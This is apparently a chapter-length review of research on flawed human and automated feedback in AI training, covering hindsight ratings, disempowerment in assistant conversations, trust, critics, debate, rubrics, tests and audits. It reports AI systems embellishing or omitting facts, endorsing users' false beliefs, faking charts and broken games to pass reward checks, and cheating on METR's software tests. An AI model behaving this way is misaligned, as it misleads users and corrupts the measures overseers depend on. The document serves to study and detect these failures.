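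The simulated outcomes can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues argue that this does limited damage because the simulator need not see the conversation, so the chatbot can't gain by distorting the simulator's predictions. Suppose that honest advice leads to a good purchase 90% of the time and embellished advice 40% of the time. A simulator that is wrong in 20% of cases, whatever the chatbot told the user, would predict good outcomes 74% of the time for honest advice and 44% for embellished advice. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, but honest advice still scores higher.

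One experiment supports this. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the small model underlying the chatbot, PPO training still produced a positive utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

The argument doesn't cover errors that the simulator and the chatbot share. If both contain the false belief that a certain supplement cures headaches, the chatbot will recommend it, the simulated headache will go away, and the judge will reward the recommendation. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't prevent this. A shared false belief had little chance to matter in the shop, where a table of product features settled every question, but it would have many more chances in medical or financial advice.

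### Approval before and after users act

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a real product, Anthropic's assistant Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false or to hand over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential", and it arises, for example, when the assistant declares someone's partner a narcissist after hearing one side of the story. Other versions of Claude classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

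Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

The ratings come from a separate set of 563,612 interactions between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the risk concerned beliefs, moral judgements or actions. This held across subject areas.

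The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was substantially below the baseline where users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted for them. It was also below the baseline where they appeared to have adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. Some wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. But where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above the baseline.

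This looks like the fall from immediate to hindsight ratings in the shopping study, but it is weaker evidence. The shoppers rated the same service twice, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations by different people. Part of the result may also follow from how the conversations were classified. A user's regret was one of the signs that an action had gone against their values, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. The researchers give this as the explanation for the low approval. Similarly, gratitude for a revelation could count as a sign of a false belief. The researchers also found no cases of adopted moral judgements among the 1.5 million conversations, so the drop for that group may rest on few examples.

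High approval also doesn't show that users were deceived about what they wanted. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may robustly want to defer to someone else. A person who asks for a decision and gets one may be satisfied for good reasons. The classifiers also could not measure anyone's real values directly.

The study also tested whether a reward model would pass on the users' preferences. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This reward model was therefore less biased than raw thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did not correct the problem. The prompts were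 artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes graded the same advice differently depending on whether it included a phrase like "you know best".

### Trust after revealed errors

A user who marks down one bad answer may still believe the next one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people learn to discount an unreliable assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

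In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right all four times persuaded 95% of them in the fifth conversation, while one that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61%. Students had little confidence on the fifth question, and about 40% would be expected to switch by chance, so the bad record had removed much, but not all, of the assistant's influence.

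An assistant's past accuracy also made its false claims easier to believe. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation, it persuaded 96% of the 24 students in that group.

In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations without learning the correct answers. The assistant's record then made no difference to how persuasive it was. It persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. Students later estimated that the unreliable assistant had made somewhat more mistakes than the reliable one, but this suspicion did not stop them from following its advice.

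The third experiment assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Assistant's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times out of four | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times out of four | 21% | 48% |

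Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, the unreliable assistant's 21% was not significantly above the roughly 3% expected by chance. People can therefore learn to resist a bad adviser when they are confident of the facts and quickly find out about its errors. The first experiment suggests they resist less well on subjects they know little about, which are the ones they are most likely to want advice on.

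Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow. In a fourth experiment, where participants again got feedback, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. In the last conversation, models with a perfect record succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 55% for models that had been right half the time. The same difference in record had no significant effect for human advisers.

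These assistants had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, and few real products are wrong every time. Participants also had nothing at stake beyond the answer to a puzzle. The experiments help explain how people learn from errors, but they provide little evidence about how often a commercial chatbot misleads its users.

For training, they imply that hindsight ratings of old answers do not necessarily make later immediate ratings more accurate. A shopper may mark down the chatbot that was wrong about the television and, a week later, give a thumbs-up to its equally false claim about a dishwasher. If the developer keeps collecting immediate ratings, each new batch can overrate false answers in the same way.

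### Illusions that nobody discovers

Everything described so far depends on someone discovering that the improvement was illusory. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, as with financial or dietary advice, or hard to interpret, as with a job application that could have failed for many reasons. In historical, political and personal matters, it may never come.

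Users sometimes learn that a product meets their needs but not that a cheaper one would have too. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest possible price. The model trained with partial hindsight recommended one at $950 and left out another at $770 that also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, and would later learn that its racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. The true utility was 770/950, or about 0.81, so the harm was modest, but the training had rewarded the chatbot for omitting the cheaper option. The researchers' "oracle hindsight", which reveals the features of every option, would expose the omission, but real customers rarely get that much information.

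Waiting longer helps only with outcomes that eventually come into view. Liang and colleagues prove that if future benefits shrink by a factor γ at each step, and the benefit at any step varies within a range R, then judging two policies after N steps misstates the difference between them by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. But the proof assumes that the rater sees the benefits and harms that have occurred by then, so it does not cover the case of the $770 dishwasher, which the customer might never hear about.

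The Claude study found a more serious version. A summary of about 50 cases describes users who came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality that Claude had endorsed. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. A language model wrote the summary, and the researchers warn that such summaries can misrepresent the conversations, but this one is consistent with the group's high approval rate. Anthropic's own account of the study also identifies false beliefs as the exception to the drop in approval.

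These users had already experienced consequences, so asking them for a second rating would probably not have helped. Someone who believes their family is spying on them may take a relative's anger as further proof. In the December sample, signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more than twice as common as signs that they regretted their actions (0.048% of conversations versus 0.018%). Both figures are probably too low, because many users who act on a conversation never return to it.

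Undiscovered illusions change the arithmetic of the pooling example. It assumed that everyone who made a new comparison knew how the advice had turned out. Suppose instead that only a share r of them know, and that the rest vote as people did before, with 30% choosing the honest answer. The honest answer's share of the new votes is then

0.8r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.5r

If 70% of the raters know the outcome, the honest answer wins 65% of the new votes, and the pooled ranking reverses after about 1,333 comparisons instead of 667. If half know, the reversal takes 4,000 comparisons. If 40% or fewer know, the honest answer never gets a majority of the new votes, so adding more comparisons won't reverse the ranking.

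A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters what happened as well as how satisfied they are. The developer can then treat ratings from people who have checked their television's resolution as hindsight, and the rest as expectations. This works for a television because the owner can look up the resolution. A user with a false belief about their family would also say they knew what had happened, so the developer would mistake their approval for hindsight.

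## Do assisted judges and automatic checks measure quality better?

Hindsight feedback corrects a rating only if the outcome later becomes known. Developers can also try to prevent rater errors by helping raters find faults while they judge or by running automatic tests. Reward-model ensembles can't correct these errors, and bias removal corrects them only for features that someone has already identified. Assisted judging and automatic tests often help, but they rely on critiques, arguments, scoring criteria or tests that can themselves be wrong.

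### Critiques that point out faults

A simple way to help judges is to give them a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. Raters listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

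The researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them (the standard errors are about 5 points). The critiques hardly changed how long raters took. The people who had planted the flaws considered 73% of the unassisted raters' criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted raters', so the assisted raters were not simply accepting more invalid criticisms. When raters judged the model's own summaries, critiques lowered the average score from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

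Assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. A model may also recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at picking out poor answers than at writing critiques that exposed them, with no clear sign that this difference shrank in larger models. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the faults in their summaries were also harder to find.

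*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. The critic learned through RLHF, so raters could have rewarded it for complaints that only sounded right. To reduce this risk, the team paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe them. Raters comparing critiques then knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention.

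CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also made more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone.

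The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of supposedly flawless answers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, for example, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that unassisted raters found.

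McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings, so they could not show that finding more bugs leads to better code. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent new errors could make RLHF less effective.

### When raters follow the assistant's mistakes

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI assistant's work help raters. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The assistant, an AI fact-checker, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Over 1,918 sentences, its verdicts were correct 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and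 people were more accurate, so the researchers focused on helping people judge those sentences.

They gave different groups of raters nine versions of the fact-checker's output. Only the version with search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). If none of the nine versions had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still reach a p-value that low about 19% of the time. In a follow-up, raters who saw the same material averaged 75.1%, though some had practised in earlier rounds.

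Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 84% to 86% on sentences where the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. Where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than they would have done alone. To see how these effects combine, suppose that the full output adds 13 points when the fact-checker is right and costs 20 points when it is wrong:

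on the 280 uncertain sentences: 0.605 × 13 − 0.395 × 20 = about 0

on all the sentences: 0.877 × 13 − 0.123 × 20 = about 9

A developer who looked only at the average over all the sentences would see a large improvement, even though raters had become worse at catching the fact-checker's mistakes. Training would then reward outputs that contain those mistakes.

An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar split. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on items the model had answered correctly but did not significantly raise it on the others. When people saw a wrong AI answer, they adopted it more than half the time.

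Jain and colleagues got their best results when they used the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people with search results and quotations for the rest. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped with the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with its confidence level made raters less accurate.

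The correct answers in this experiment came from other human raters, whom the researchers describe as high-quality. If those raters made the same mistake as the fact-checker, the mistake would have counted as correct.

### Debate before a judge

A single assistant can mislead a rater by leaving out evidence. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Each debater can win by exposing faults in the other's case. The hope is that a judge who could not solve the problem alone can still follow the dispute.

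In a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models debated questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Judges reached more accurate verdicts after a debate than with a single adviser, but the advantage shrank when they could see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

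The comparison may also have favoured debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the single adviser in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant is wrong less often than that on most tasks, and usually argues for an answer it chose itself.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who often started with false beliefs. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three rounds, and the participants chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). A separate group questioned a single adviser that argued for one of the statements, and the group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

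This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would make the standard error about 5 points. The group with one adviser also started from a higher level. The final difference between the groups was about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

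Elasky and colleagues tried a simpler arrangement with coding problems and logic puzzles, in which no model had to defend an assigned answer. One model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

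In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. This helps training because a policy earns a reward for every wrong solution the judge accepts.

Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges often summarised the criticism without checking it. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit in any pair, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs to compare.

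Raters may also ignore a debate. Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters two opposing arguments from the fact-checker. These raters were about as accurate as unassisted raters, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong.

Debaters can also win because of how they present an argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), confident advisers arguing for false claims about Covid and the climate sharply reduced the accuracy of AI judges. Debate protected the judges better, but speaking order affected their verdicts. Training debaters to win may make these problems worse. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found less reward hacking after debate training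 than after ordinary training on AI feedback.

The models may not need to compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a collaborative method for resolving disagreements led to more accurate verdicts than debate in 10 of 12 conditions, all with AI judges.

### Written scoring criteria

A developer can also give the judge a list of things to check. In *C2* (April 2026), Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much the quality of this list matters. They trained two small language models as judges and tested them on pairs of answers in which the worse one had the more attractive style. Each list contained yes-or-no questions and an explanation of why they suited the prompt.

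The underlying models wrote five lists for each pair, and GPT-5 graded each list from 1 to 5. The researchers then selected 300 pairs that had at least one good list (4 or 5) and one poor list (1 or 2).

| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy of Tulu 3 judge | Accuracy of Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random list | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good list | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor list | 39.6% | 49.3% |

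Good criteria raised accuracy by 8.2 and 13.6 points (before rounding), while poor ones lowered it by about 11 and 12. The random lists produced no gain on average, so a developer who adds criteria without checking them may gain nothing.

The reported gains from good criteria are probably too high. GPT-5 graded each list of criteria partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, which requires knowing the right answer, and a developer who needs help judging doesn't know that. The judges were also language models rather than people. When Wu and Aji had crowdworkers score each aspect of an answer separately, the crowdworkers' evaluations did not significantly improve.

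Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, trains a model to write useful criteria and a judge to reject misleading ones. For each pair of answers with a recorded preference, the model writes 16 lists of criteria. A list counts as helpful if it leads the judge to pick the preferred answer with more confidence than without a list, and as misleading if it does the same for the rejected answer. Training on these examples raised the Qwen3 judge's accuracy on the full benchmark from 81.3% to 87.8%, but the Tulu 3 judge's only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

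Under this definition, a list is helpful if it reproduces the recorded preference. If raters preferred a polished wrong answer, a list that rewards polish would count as helpful, and one that exposes the mistake would count as misleading.

Policies can also appear to satisfy a criterion without doing so. *CogEvol*, an August 2026 report from a company that makes AI models for education, gives an example from slide generation. Part of the reward came from rules about how charts should look. The policy learned to imitate charts with styled text, which the rules did not cover, and the developers had to add a penalty for fake charts.

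### Teaching games that only looked finished

A program can directly test properties such as whether a button works. *CogEvol* shows why such tests matter when training models to create interactive web pages, including educational games. At first, AI judges scored these pages mainly from screenshots. When games made up a third of one training batch, the model's score on games fell by 12.1 points. Its games looked good in the opening screenshot but did not work properly.

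The developers then added a program that opened each page in a browser and operated its controls. Pages that did not respond received a reward of zero. When the developers repeated the training with the same starting model and data, the score on games now rose by 5.8 points. Under the new checks, a larger model trained with the old reward scored 18.8 out of 100 on games, compared with 57.6 for one trained with the new reward. The company used the same checks for training and evaluation, so these gains may partly reflect the models learning to pass the checks.

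Its developers also compared the reward with independent human ratings of 128 pages, on a scale from 0 to 5. The automatic check gave zero to 18 pages, which looked complete but did not respond. Human raters gave 13 of the 18 some credit, though the 18 averaged only 0.32, compared with about 1.25 for all 128. Even a little credit can affect training, because the training method compares several outputs for the same prompt. If none of them works, the most attractive broken page still gets the highest relative reward.

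A check can also reject good work. When the company was collecting training examples, an early version of its test recognised only certain kinds of control. The developers corrected it and recovered 4,412 wrongly excluded examples. The browser program also can't detect when a page that responds to every click teaches incorrect physics.

### What tests and proof checkers leave out

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are much better than a hurried reader at catching code that looks right but doesn't work. But they cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 34 randomly chosen tests is

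0.99^34 = about 71%

With 300 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. These figures assume that the program's faults are unrelated to the choice of tests, an assumption that may fail once a policy trains on the results. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the policy learned to pass the kind of simple test that raters write, but its programs barely became more correct.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a mathematical claim and its proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that each step follows from the rules. An accepted proof covers every case of the claim, and a persuasive style has no effect on the result. However, a person still has to check that the formal claim matches the intended one. If a definition is wrong or the assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof may establish something trivial. Reading one short statement is far easier than checking a long proof,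 but it still depends on a person noticing mistakes.

Passing a test is also poor evidence of ability if the model can get the answer in a way the designers did not intend. In June, METR (2026) reported this problem in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The automatic scoring counted some runs as successes even though the model had exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In some cases, the model obtained information about the answers that the designers had meant to hide.

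METR detected such cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

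The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all the estimates use the same model and the same recorded attempts. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But any cheating that METR missed still counts as a success and raises the estimate. Discarding the cheating attempts instead left METR without data for several informative long tasks.

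The test suite adds to the uncertainty because only 5 of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

A developer would have to decide how to treat the same attempts in training. If the automatic score counts them as successes, reinforcement learning makes them more common. METR could reclassify attempts because it had looked at how the model reached its results, but a reward based only on the final score doesn't include that information.

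### An audit of approved outputs

Whichever method a developer uses, experts can check a random sample of the outputs it approves. Suppose that approval rises from 74% to 82% between two versions of a model. Experts who don't know which version they are judging then examine 200 approved outputs from each. They find faults in 16 outputs from the old version (8%) and 40 from the new one (20%). The share of all outputs that are both approved and sound is

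approval rate × (1 − share of approved outputs with faults)

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 74% | 82% |
| Approved and sound | 0.74 × 0.92 = 68.1% | 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6% |
| Approved but faulty | 0.74 × 0.08 = 5.9% | 0.82 × 0.20 = 16.4% |

Approval has gone up by 8 points, but the share of approved and sound outputs appears to have fallen by about 2.5. The experts checked only a sample, so this fall has a margin of error. If the developer knows the approval rates precisely, the standard error of the change is

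√(0.74² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.82² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 200) = about 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 7.8 points to a rise of 2.9. The audit therefore does not establish that the new version produces fewer approved and sound outputs. It does rule out an 8-point gain, which would be almost four standard errors above the estimate. If the approval rates themselves came from only 1,000 ratings per version, the interval would widen to between a fall of 8.7 points and a rise of 3.7, which still excludes 8.

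The increase in faults among approved outputs is much clearer, at 12 points with an interval from about 5 to 19. To establish the 2.5-point fall as well, the experts would have to check roughly 920 approved outputs per version, assuming the percentages stayed the same.

This audit does not measure the quality of all the model's outputs, because some rejected ones may be sound. If 30% of the rejected outputs were sound in both versions, the total share of sound outputs would have fallen from 75.9% in the old version to 71.0% in the new one. If the old version's rejected outputs were all faulty and the new version's were all sound, the total would have risen from 68.1% to 83.6%. Experts can settle this by also checking a sample of rejected outputs.

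Experts also miss faults. If they catch only two-thirds of them in each version, the true fault rates among approved outputs are 12% and 30%. The share of outputs that are both approved and sound then falls from 65.1% to 57.4%, a drop of nearly 8 points instead of 2.5. If the new version's faults are also harder to spot, the drop is larger still.
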